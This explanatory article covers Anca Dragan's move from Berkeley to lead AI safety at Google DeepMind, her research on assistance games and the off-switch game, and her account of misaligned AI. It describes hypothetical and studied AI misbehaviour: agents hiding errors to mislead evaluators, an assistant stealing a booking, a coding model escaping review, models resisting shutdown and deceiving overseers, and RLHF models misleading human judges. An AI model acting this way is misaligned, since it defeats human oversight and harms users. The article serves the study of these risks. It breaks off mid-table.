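# Anca Dragan's move from Berkeley to leading AI safety at Google DeepMind

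## The appointment, her reasons and the first reactions

Anca Dragan is a computer scientist and roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how a machine can work out what people want from it. On 21 February 2024 Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, announced a new organisation, AI Safety and Alignment, led by Dragan. Until then her research had mostly involved robots, cars and simulated agents. She became responsible for the safety of a chatbot already on the market and the company's preparations for much stronger systems.

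Alignment, which Dragan also calls value alignment, means making an AI system pursue what people want. Engineers steer such a system with a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions, and they design or train the system to maximise that score. Good reward functions are hard to write. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) looked back on her work with self-driving cars and asked when a car may cross a double line. She noted that this is illegal in California, but that people would sometimes want the car to do it, and somebody has to tell the car when.

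Language models such as Gemini are trained partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In the industry Dragan was joining, "frontier model" means one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

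### Career before Google DeepMind

Dragan took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Her subject, according to the biographical note *Anca Dragan*, was legible motion planning, or making a robot move so that a person watching can tell early what it is reaching for. She also worked on the reverse problem. In one demonstration she steered a robot by moving in front of a Microsoft Kinect, a motion-sensing camera, while the robot tried to infer which object she wanted it to pick up.

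Dragan joined the Berkeley faculty in 2015 and started the InterACT Lab, which develops algorithms for interaction between people and AI systems, including robots. She also helped found the Berkeley AI Research Lab, according to her biography on the conference-talk site Underline, and is a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded CHAI with a group of colleagues in 2016 to study the safety of advanced AI. The assistance game came out of Dragan's Berkeley years. In this model, a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows it, so the machine must learn it while helping.

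For six years Dragan also spent one day a week at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. She was a staff research scientist and advised the Behavior team, which predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's response. In a 2019 interview on Waymo's blog, *Why Some Give and Take Could Help Self-Driving Cars Negotiate*, she said that the company called her, she replied that she already had a full-time job, and they agreed on part-time consulting. She chose Waymo because its cars already worked well enough for subtle problems to matter, such as negotiating a merge with a human driver. Her expertise would have been of little use to a company still struggling to detect objects on the road.

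### The start date and the organisation

Ten weeks before the public announcement in February 2024, Dragan told an alignment workshop in New Orleans that she had signed up as director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and was taking leave from Berkeley (Dragan, 2023, *Optimized Misalignment*). *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) dates the meeting to 10 and 11 December 2023. In a talk ten and a half months later, on 24 October 2024, she spoke of having had the job for "almost a year", so she probably started around the turn of the year. The February date is when the organisation was unveiled. FAR.AI, the non-profit that published both talks, has swapped their titles. The programme of the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* (2024) gives "Optimised Misalignment" as her subject in October 2024.

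In New Orleans, Dragan said the post covered both near-term and long-term risks, from then-current generative models to the next ones and the ones after those. She would work closely with Google's responsibility staff and build up a larger alignment group in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she would also be. The following October, she added that besides setting the research strategy, a good part of her job was explaining to senior people at Google and other companies what exactly there was to worry about.

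Kyle Wiggers reported the February announcement for TechCrunch under the headline *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety*. The organisation combined the company's existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers specialising in generative AI. Its near-term tasks for Gemini included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and keeping the models from amplifying bias. It would also have a new team for AGI safety. Google would not say how many people it planned to hire.

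In August 2024, Dragan and her co-authors gave a clearer account of the structure in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The Gemini Safety team handled safety training for the current models. Another team, Voices of All in Alignment, worked on how to deal with differences in people's values and viewpoints. The AGI Safety & Alignment team had two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment's work included mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and scalable oversight (methods that help people judge AI work too complex for them to check unaided). Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the company's framework for responding to them.

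The AGI team had grown out of an older one that had published research before Dragan arrived. She shared its leadership with Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, was executive sponsor. Shah, who ran AGI safety and alignment from day to day, had been a student in her Berkeley lab. The organisation's output after February 2024 therefore partly continues the work of people who were there before her, some of whom had trained partly under her.

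### Why she went

Dragan told the New Orleans audience that, with AI capabilities increasing, it was time for her to contribute to alignment in industry as well. She said robotics had been a way to do alignment in the near term, because robots were the systems that needed aligning, and that the new job extended the same work to systems that had become more capable.

Dragan told TechCrunch by email that her lab had been working on value alignment in anticipation of stronger AI, and that her interest dated back to her doctorate on robots that infer people's goals and make their own goals clear. She guessed that Legg and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, had wanted her partly for this research experience and partly for her attitude that work on present-day harms and work on catastrophic risks are compatible, since the technical solutions often overlap and progress on one helps the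 other. Neither man's account of the decision appears alongside hers.

Dragan's accounts of how she became interested in alignment are broadly consistent, though the later ones are a little tidier. In December 2023 she said that early in her robotics career she had not worried about objectives, because robots could not even pick things up without hitting something. She began to worry at Berkeley, when she watched DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has a clear definition of winning, but very little else in life does, so she wondered how anyone would give increasingly powerful AI the right objective. The abstract of *What to optimize for*, her invited talk at a machine learning conference in July 2025, traces the concern further back, to an intuition in graduate school that what to optimise was a deeper question than how. The two accounts are compatible, since she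 could have thought the question deep for years before it alarmed her. Either way, she had been working on it for the better part of a decade before Google DeepMind hired her, so her interest in alignment seems unlikely to have come with the job.

In 2019 Dragan said about Waymo that she could either help a laggard catch up or help push the most advanced technology forward, and that as a scientist she found the latter more impactful. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher would join a laboratory with a frontier model, but applying this to her move to Google DeepMind is an inference. In 2023 she spoke of rising capabilities and did not compare Google DeepMind with its rivals.

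Dragan's view that the remedies for present and future harms overlap seems reasonable, given what she says her teams do. Their work includes helping models better understand human preferences, enabling people to oversee those models with full information, and making the models resistant to adversarial attacks. A chatbot that gives medical advice needs all of this now, and a far more capable system would need it more.

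One of Dragan's colleagues, however, saw less overlap. A commenter on the August 2024 post argued that the AGI team should make practical defences, which can be tested against today's attacks, its main work. A member of the team replied that most of the work of making current models safe has little relevance to AGI safety, especially misalignment, and guessed that focusing on it alone would slow the research by about a factor of ten. The same person granted that practical work exposes problems nobody would have thought of otherwise, and said that the company drew no sharp line between the two groups' projects. The disagreement with Dragan is smaller than it sounds, because she was talking about techniques and her colleague was mostly talking about how people spend their time, much of which goes into putting known methods into a product. Still, the organisation would have little need for separate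 teams if the two kinds of work were the same.

### The first reactions

The press responded first, and warily. Wiggers opened his article with examples of what Gemini would do if prompted in the right way, such as writing deceptive material about the coming American presidential election, and he treated Google's new investment in safety as the company's official account. The trade site CXOToday was blunter. Its writer thought Google was trying to cover its tracks and deflect angry policymakers, spoke of tokenism, and complained that the company had said almost nothing about how the organisation would work or what new roles it would create.

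The simplest form of this charge doesn't fit the dates. Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023 and Dragan announced her new job within a week, so the company must have recruited her before the public knew what Gemini would get wrong. The suspicion about timing may still be right about Google's choice to publicise the organisation in February. CXOToday's complaint about missing detail was fair when it was made, and the August post answered much of it. According to the post, the AGI team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and another 37 per cent in 2024 up to August, or about 90 per cent in total. That much hiring suggests more than a token effort, but most of the 2023 growth came before Dragan joined, and the figures are imprecise. One of the team admitted that the boundaries behind them were somewhat arbitrary and that any headcount between 30 and 50 was defensible.

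Wiggers also asked why Google DeepMind needed a new AGI safety team when its Scalable Alignment team in London was already working on much the same problem. Google did not explain, and Wiggers noted only that the new team would be in the United States, near the company's headquarters. Dragan had explained in December that the Bay Area group was part of a larger investment in safety, and had invited people who lived there to get in touch. By August the AGI work appeared as a single team with scalable oversight as one of its branches, so it seems to have been consolidated rather than duplicated.

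His doubts about Dragan herself concerned her time and her past. He understood that she would divide her week between Google DeepMind and Berkeley, and thought that problems as grave as AGI safety might deserve a director's full attention. She answered that the research in the two places was complementary, which is true but does not give her more time. A better answer is her leave of absence, which she had announced in New Orleans and which her biography on Underline confirms. She still kept some ties to Berkeley. She had students in the lab when she announced the move, and in October 2024 she spoke of an appointment in psychology and an institute that she ran as current. It is unknown how much time these commitments took.

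Wiggers thought that Dragan's consulting for Waymo might raise eyebrows, because its cars had been involved in incidents on the road. In 2019 she had praised the company's safety culture, saying that outsiders did not realise how seriously its staff took safety, and that testing and validation had turned out to be harder than she had supposed. But she said this on Waymo's own blog, a few lines below a recruitment notice and several years before the incidents, so the interview is weak evidence. Her part-time role is more relevant, because she advised on prediction and planning and on the roadmap for bringing more machine learning into the cars. She therefore has some responsibility for how they behave, though she did not run the fleet.

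Alignment researchers have published very little about the appointment itself. Commenters on the August post praised the team's research, and one singled out its tests for dangerous capabilities, but they did not discuss who led the team. Dragan sat on the programme committee of the October 2024 workshop with the computer scientist Dawn Song and her own former student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. She clearly had standing in the field, but that does not show whether the field as a whole welcomed her move or objected to it. Published comments from roboticists, whose discipline she was leaving for the time being, are even harder to find.

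## How her Berkeley research taught machines what people want

Dragan's method assumes that people act, roughly, to get what they want, so a machine can infer their goals by watching what they do. She first developed it for the movements of a robot arm. At Berkeley, she and her students extended it to goals in general, including goals that people cannot write down.

### Goals in movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it. Legible motion was the subject of Dragan's doctorate. Suppose two objects stand close together on a table. A robot that reaches straight for the right-hand one moves predictably, but for much of the way it could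 be heading for either. If it swings out to the right first, its path is less predictable, but anyone watching can tell early which object it will grasp.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, gave the mathematics. Every path has a cost, such as its length. The observer expects cheap paths, and a path becomes exponentially less likely in the observer's eyes as its cost rises. Bayes' rule then turns the expectation around (∝ means "is proportional to"):

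P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

A goal is probable if the movement so far would be an efficient start towards it. A robot can use this to infer what a person is reaching for. It can also plan its own path to make its goal obvious as early as possible. In tests, extreme exaggeration confused novice users and made them less sure what the robot was doing, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a path could stray from the expected one. They acknowledged that they had not solved the problem of working out what each observer considers efficient.

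### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a whole reward function from behaviour, rather than a single goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using it directly. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would learn to want coffee from watching her in the morning. Second, a robot learns less from watching an expert make coffee efficiently than from being taught by her, because a teacher would also show it where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

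Their alternative, the assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The reward depends on the state s, the players' actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. At the start the person sees θ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value of θ was beforehand. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the rules don't need to specify either behavior.

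The robot's belief is a probability distribution over θ. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that the players can do as well as possible with strategies that depend only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

They used an example with paperclips and staples to show that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot. A person makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If she considered only her own turn, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that expected this kind of behaviour would conclude only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but a robot that understands she is signalling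 a near-even preference makes 50 of each, worth 50.

To update its belief, the robot needs to know how a person with a given θ would act. The usual model is

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

and the update is again Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β the person almost always chooses the best option. In between, the person often makes small mistakes but rarely serious ones. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

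At first, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the computation grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which Dragan co-wrote, removed that exponential factor and the need to assume a perfectly rational person. In the larger games that could then be solved, the person taught through her actions, the robot interpreted them as teaching, and she ended up better off.

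### A robot and a house of cards

In her October 2024 talk, Dragan recalled an early worry about a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds a beautifully laid-out house of cards there. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from her papers.

Clearing the cards away is worth +2 if they don't matter to anyone and −10 if they do. Leaving them is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.5 for the interruption and, for simplicity, always gets a true answer. If p is the probability that the cards don't matter, clearing is worth 2p − 10(1 − p), or 12p − 10, on average. Asking is worth 2p − 0.5 on average, because the robot will clear the cards only if told they don't matter.

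| p | Clear | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −7.60 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | −4.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | −2.80 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 0 | 1.48 |

Asking is best for any p between 0.25 and 0.95. At p = 0.6, a robot that treated its best guess as certain would clear the cards and lose 2.8 on average, while asking would have gained 0.7.

Now suppose p is 0.5 and the person twice approves the robot's plan for the table. Each approval has probability 0.9 if the cards do not matter and 0.1 if they do, so each multiplies the odds that they do not matter by nine. The odds go from 1:1 to 81:1, p rises to about 0.99, and the robot clears the table.

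But the person may have been in another room and never seen the cards. She would then have approved just as readily whether they mattered or not, so her approvals carry no information and p should have stayed at 0.5. The robot computes a gain of nearly 2 from an action whose average value is −4.

The exponential model makes this worse. If β is about 1.1, the model predicts that the person will approve a harmless clearing nine times in ten but a harmful one only about once in 59,000, because so much is at stake. A single approval would therefore be almost enough to conclude that the clearing is harmless.

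### What uncertainty buys

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to shutdown. A robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, giving a person the chance to press the off switch. If she presses it exactly when the plan would be bad for her, waiting prevents the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. For the cards at p = 0.5, acting at once is worth −4, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1. The robot therefore has an incentive not to disable its off switch. If it were already certain about the cards, it would gain nothing by waiting.

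People also press the switch by mistake. For a noisily rational person, and a robot whose belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the person's chance of letting the plan go ahead rises with its true value, E[π′] is its average under the robot's belief, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is unsure of the plan's value and she is a good judge of it. If the robot is confident and her decisions are erratic, it expects to do better by ignoring her. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

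This makes the result weaker than it first looks. A robot grows more certain as it keeps learning, while the person goes on making mistakes, so the robot can lose its reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed for a related game that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Designers cannot simply make the robot more uncertain, because too much uncertainty makes it useless, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

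A written instruction is evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagined an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later meets lava. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors had the robot ask instead what Alice might have wanted, given that she wrote this reward for that setting:

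P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the setting Alice had in mind)

Alice's map had no lava, so what she wrote fits a true reward with a huge penalty for lava just as well as one with no penalty. The robot should conclude that it doesn't know which of the two she wants.

Doubt about the reward would not be enough to keep the robot safe, because a robot that maximises its average reward over all the possibilities behaves exactly as if it were sure of the average. In the off-switch game doubt matters because the robot can learn from the person, but here it had nobody to ask. The team therefore made the robot cautious by having it choose the route that did best under the worst of a sample of plausible rewards. In simple simulated worlds it reliably avoided the lava, even in a harder version where none of its sensors was built to detect lava. It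 did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that first sorted the terrain into the familiar types. The inference was harder in that case because the robot had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a reward that was a simple function of its raw sensor readings. A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that engineers make simple, unsystematic errors, which the team had yet to check with human subjects.

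Even the state of a room is evidence of what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which Dragan co-authored, starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. In its example, a robot has orders to go to a door, and a vase stands in the way. The robot considers the histories that could have led to the room it sees and works out which rewards make that room likely. If Alice had not cared about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. The carpet would look the same whatever she thought of it, so the robot learns nothing about her preferences for carpets. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) makes the same argument about a house of cards. Somebody put a lot of effort into building it, so they must have cared about it. In the worked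 example, p should start well below 0.5 before anyone has given an opinion.

The robot in the 2019 paper avoided the vase and, without being instructed to, started picking apples once it saw a basket with apples in it. Rival methods, which penalised any change to the surroundings, left the apples on the trees. The robot did break a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because her leaving that one intact showed nothing about what she wanted. These tests took place in small grid worlds whose workings the robot already knew. The later version by Lindner and Shah dropped some of these assumptions and taught a simulated cheetah to balance, imperfectly, on its front leg from a snapshot of another doing so. They expected their simple learning techniques to fail in much bigger environments. Even in principle, this kind of inference would miss some preferences, such as people's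 desire for oxygen in the atmosphere, because people did not put it there.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to the programme is that people are not noisily rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) warned that the standard models could lead to unsound inferences from real data, and worked out how far behaviour can depart from each model before that happens. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a completely error-free model of human behaviour will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

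In December 2023 Dragan called the noisily rational model "completely wrong", though useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a simulated short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Across the experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt the robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself. Some irrational behaviour even helped, if the robot modelled it correctly.

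*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), which Hong and Bhatia wrote with Dragan, examines how accurate the model of a person has to be. A tiny error in the wrong place can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This is a good reason to keep improving models of people, but it guarantees little when the model's error is large, as it may be when a robot overlooks what a person could see.

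Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, with Dragan and Russell as co-authors, studied that case for RLHF. In their example an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the person tends to read a clean log as good news, training rewards the agent for hiding a failed installation. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better by making the person overestimate it more. A suspicious person creates the opposite problem, overjustification. The agent then fills the log with detail nobody wants, because a silent success would look like no work at all. Lang and colleagues proved that whenever RLHF on such partial views prefers an inferior way of acting to the best one, the result shows at least one of these faults. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same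 log.)

In Dragan's own, more everyday example, she asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

Lang and colleagues found that telling the learning system what the person could see, and what she believed about the rest, can still fail, even with a perfect model of her beliefs and unlimited feedback. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her feedback reveals only the average value she places on the two cases. Many different reward functions share that average, and some of them favour hiding errors. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. The version corrected for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though the team attributed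 one of those to luck. More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed the fourth. For that, the person would have to see more or be able to question the system about what she missed.

### What carried over to language models

The basic inference carried over to language models almost unchanged. When a person compares two answers from a language model, the probability that she prefers the better one depends, in the standard reward model, on β times the difference in value. This is the exponential formula applied to two options. Lang and colleagues note that RLHF can count as a special case of the assistance problem. Dragan says that Dorsa Sadigh, one of her Berkeley students, was doing RLHF "before it was cool".

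RLHF mostly dropped the uncertainty about what people want. In Dragan's account, it jumps to a single estimate of the reward, and one lesson of her Berkeley years is that this causes problems. If raters like answers with a few emojis, a single estimate may record only that emojis are good, and training then fills every answer with them. A system that kept a full distribution could represent that it had no feedback on answers with many emojis. She was clear that this does not fix systematically biased feedback, and the house of cards example supports her. The robot in that example kept a proper distribution throughout and still reached 0.99, because it was wrong about what the approvals meant.

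The hand-built grid worlds did not carry over either, and language models now supply much of the common sense that the methods in the vase and lava papers were designed to infer. The full assistance game remains a proposal for such models. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled it up to a Minecraft task in which an assistant that doesn't know the design helps a person build a structure. A new algorithm, which extends the game-playing system AlphaZero and separates predicting from acting, produced much more effective assistants than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper ends with a recipe for replacing RLHF in language models. Unlike RLHF, it would require a model of how a person will respond to what the assistant does.

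## How her account of the danger changed

In 2017 Dragan worried about machines that do what their designers wrote instead of what the designers meant. By October 2024 she was also worried about machines that know what people want but secretly pursue something else. She explained part of this change herself, and the rest is inference from two interviews, an undated profile and a signature.

### Her statements from 2017 to 2024

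Dragan signed the Asilomar Principles, guidelines for AI from a January 2017 conference. In *Anca Dragan Interview*, Conn (2017) asked her about them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She said an immediate risk was that AI agents would behave in unwanted and surprising ways, because people are bad at specifying objectives. She thought science fiction was far from the real risks, and said that robots "aren't going to try to revolt against humanity" but would optimise whatever people told them to. But she already saw how a robot might resist control. If designers required it to obey every instruction to switch off, a sufficiently intelligent robot might stop them from giving the instruction. She admitted that this sounded "far off and abstract".

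Her concern was much the same in March 2020, when Lex Fridman interviewed her for his podcast. She worried about reward functions that fail in situations their designers never tested, and she did not want robots to take people literally. When Fridman brought up Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, she said she preferred a machine that keeps adjusting its estimate of what people want.

Her profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Anca Dragan*, contains her most sceptical statement. She was "highly skeptical" that general AI would follow soon from the progress then being made. In the next sentence she wrote that current ways of designing AI fail to prevent side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even with capable but narrow tools. The profile is undated, but she probably wrote it between 2021 and 2023. It lists her as an associate professor, a rank she reached after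 January 2017, and doesn't mention Google DeepMind. It also belongs to a community of researchers that *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential* describes alongside the institute's fellowships, which opened in September 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021).

In May 2023 Dragan signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It appeared two months after an open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. An archived copy of the Center's page from 31 May lists her among the signatories as a Berkeley professor, more than six months before she announced her new job. Hassabis and Legg,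 who would soon be her superiors, also signed.

The profile and the signature are compatible, though they look like a change of mind. The statement gives no date for dangerous AI and no account of how it would cause extinction, and Dragan already thought that narrow systems could be catastrophic. A reader may still infer that she came to expect general AI sooner, since she cited rising capabilities when she announced her move in a talk in December 2023. But she did not say so in that talk or in another in October 2024, five months after the extreme-risks paper in *Science*, and she did not mention her earlier scepticism in either.

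### The two changes she describes

Dragan's October 2024 talk collected the arguments that had worked best when she explained the danger to executives and other companies. She noted that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accused AI laboratories of playing dice with humanity's future, while Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, called such worries science fiction. She thought clever people were talking past each other, and that the remedy was to explain the technical route to harm one assumption at a time. She warned that her version was oversimplified, and its arguments were also selected for their persuasiveness. She listed misuse, accidents and systemic risks alongside this danger, and did not claim it was the most important.

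In the talk, Dragan corrected two of her earlier beliefs. Nine or ten years before, she had feared that a robot would not know what people value, as in the house of cards example. Language models removed most of that fear, since Gemini can tell that the owner probably cares about the cards. Now she worried that a model would pursue a different goal despite knowing that people disapproved, because developers have no reliable way to turn that knowledge into the goal they train it on. Instead, they fit a reward model to human feedback, which can be wrong about things the language model understands.

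In December 2023 Dragan welcomed large models' understanding of human behaviour as a way to improve the models of people that her methods depend on. Ten months later she still found that promising, but she also saw the same understanding as part of the threat.

Dragan also changed her mind about reinforcement learning (RL), which she said she "used to naively think" was too weak to discover clever ways of pursuing a goal. She now thought that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, might already supply the ability to plan. In that case, she said, "RL doesn't have to be that good," because it would only have to find by chance a way to direct that ability at a goal that produces good-looking behaviour in training.

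### How a learned goal goes wrong

Dragan uses the term "optimized misalignment" for harm from a system that competently pursues an unintended goal. It requires both a bad goal and a capable agent. She thought that bad goals already existed in 2024, but that models could do little of consequence and did not optimise well in unfamiliar situations.

A goal can go wrong because people give mistaken feedback. In the restaurant example, Dragan approves of a reservation without knowing that the assistant stole it from another customer. In a second version, the assistant doesn't tell her that the restaurant is full and instead persuades her that she would rather eat somewhere else, and she approves again. People may also reward a convincing answer over a factual one when they don't know the facts, or reward an assistant for feeding an addiction they want to quit.

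A goal can also go wrong because something important never came up in training, like the lava in her Berkeley work. Dragan's new example was a reward model that has learned to value happiness as the user experiences it. In it, new science years later makes it possible to build glasses that make the world look wonderful. Nothing in training showed that fake happiness was bad, so the reward model gives a high score to handing out the glasses. She apologised for how much this sounded like science fiction and asked the audience for a better example.

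Other things are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A little persuasion helps a tutor, and some tasks require a little power-seeking, so training rewards both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people value x units of persuasion at 4x − x², so anything over four units does harm. If training contains only amounts between 0 and 1, a reward model can fit the ratings quite well with the straight line 3x. At half a unit the line gives 1.5 and the true value is 1.75, and at one unit both are 3. An agent trained with this reward model will produce ten units if it can, because the line gives 30 there, although the true value is −60.

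Dragan said that all of this depends on differences between training and use, such as longer tasks, new situations, new information or new instructions. That is true of the glasses and persuasion examples, but less true of the restaurant example, where the assistant already steals the table during training and is rewarded for it. Broader training would help with those differences, but it would not help a person who cannot see what she is approving.

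### How a model might come to plan

Dragan took her coding example from Shah. In it, a model gets good feedback when the code it writes goes into use. The code is efficient and passes the tests, but has subtle faults that reviewers miss. The reward model learns to reward getting code deployed, which is slightly different from writing code that does what people want. Later, the developers trust the model enough to use it for AI research and stop checking everything it writes. If it pursues the learned goal well, its best plan is then to escape review permanently and deploy as much code as it can. Dragan compared the result to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that fills the world with paperclips because it was told to make them.

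For a bad reward to produce this outcome, the model must also notice that its circumstances have changed, work out what it can now do, and carry out a plan unlike anything it did in training. Dragan called this a crux of her argument and said that if models cannot pursue goals coherently in new situations, "I think we're okay."

She gave several ways in which language models might learn to pursue goals. Much human writing records people pursuing goals, so to predict what a person will do next, a model might infer the person's goal, plan towards it using its own picture of how the world works, and predict the first step of the plan. Later training could change the part of the network that represents the goal and leave the planning intact. Pretraining might also produce a model that pursues goals of its own, including power, because such goals explain so much of what people do.

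If pretraining produced no planning, developers might add it themselves. They could use the pretrained model to predict the consequences of actions, search through possible sequences of actions as AlphaZero does, and train the model on the results for many goals. A single network trained for all those goals might learn to plan for a new one without search. Dragan called this ability "amortized planning", because the model does the work of planning in training and reuses it afterwards. She allowed that a model might instead have rules of thumb that work widely enough to have the same effect.

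She worried less about planning in a model's written reasoning, which people can monitor, than about planning inside the network, which would be harder to see. She mentioned early research that had found signs of one form of reinforcement learning inside language models, but offered no proof that they plan internally. She claimed that ruling out every route would be very hard. That is enough to justify research, but it gives little indication of how likely any route is.

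### Why the combination would reward deception

A model that wrongly believes people want endless code has no reason to hide what it is doing, so they will notice and correct it. But if it knows they would object, it can achieve its goal on a large scale only by keeping them from finding out or from stopping it. Dragan's two changes of mind therefore reinforce each other, because a model with the wrong goal has more reason to deceive people if it understands them better, and is more able to do so if it plans better.

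This argument applies only if the model has a goal that extends beyond its current task. A model that only wants to finish the current job, and does not mind being switched off afterwards, gains little from prolonged concealment, though it may still misreport that one job, as the restaurant assistant does. Dragan also assumed that developers would train models to ask for oversight before consequential decisions. Without such training, a model that wrongly believed it had approval could do great damage before anyone noticed.

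People often asked Dragan how a model could be smart enough to scheme and yet too dumb to understand that nobody wants the result. She replied that a model able to anticipate the consequences of such a plan would probably also know that people do not want code or paperclips everywhere, but that knowing what people want would not make it the model's goal. This resolves the apparent contradiction, because people too can understand what others want and do something else, but it does not show that training will produce such a model. In the discussion afterwards, she said that she had "no idea" what current models know about human values, though they seemed to be getting better.

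If the model knows what people want, developers could just ask it, an approach Dragan thought "really promising" but not yet reliable. In her example, making people truly happy is hard and costly, so someone asks a model whether it would instead make them merely think they were happy. The model said no when asked for a yes or no and an explanation, because the happiness would be fake, but it said yes when asked only for a yes or no. This is the weakest of her replies, since it rests on the inconsistency of models in 2024, which better models may overcome. Even a consistent model might pursue a different goal in its work, though, so developers would still have to train it to act on what it says.

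### The evidence on learned rewards

Dragan cited a recent paper from Berkeley, Anthropic and a few other places as evidence that RLHF can go wrong. She gave no title, but her description fits *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which she did not write. The team trained two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

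The team tried two reward models for the answers, one general and one task-specific, both fitted to human judgements. They had too few human ratings of the programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which was similar to how their evaluators checked it.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before RLHF | After RLHF |
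|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
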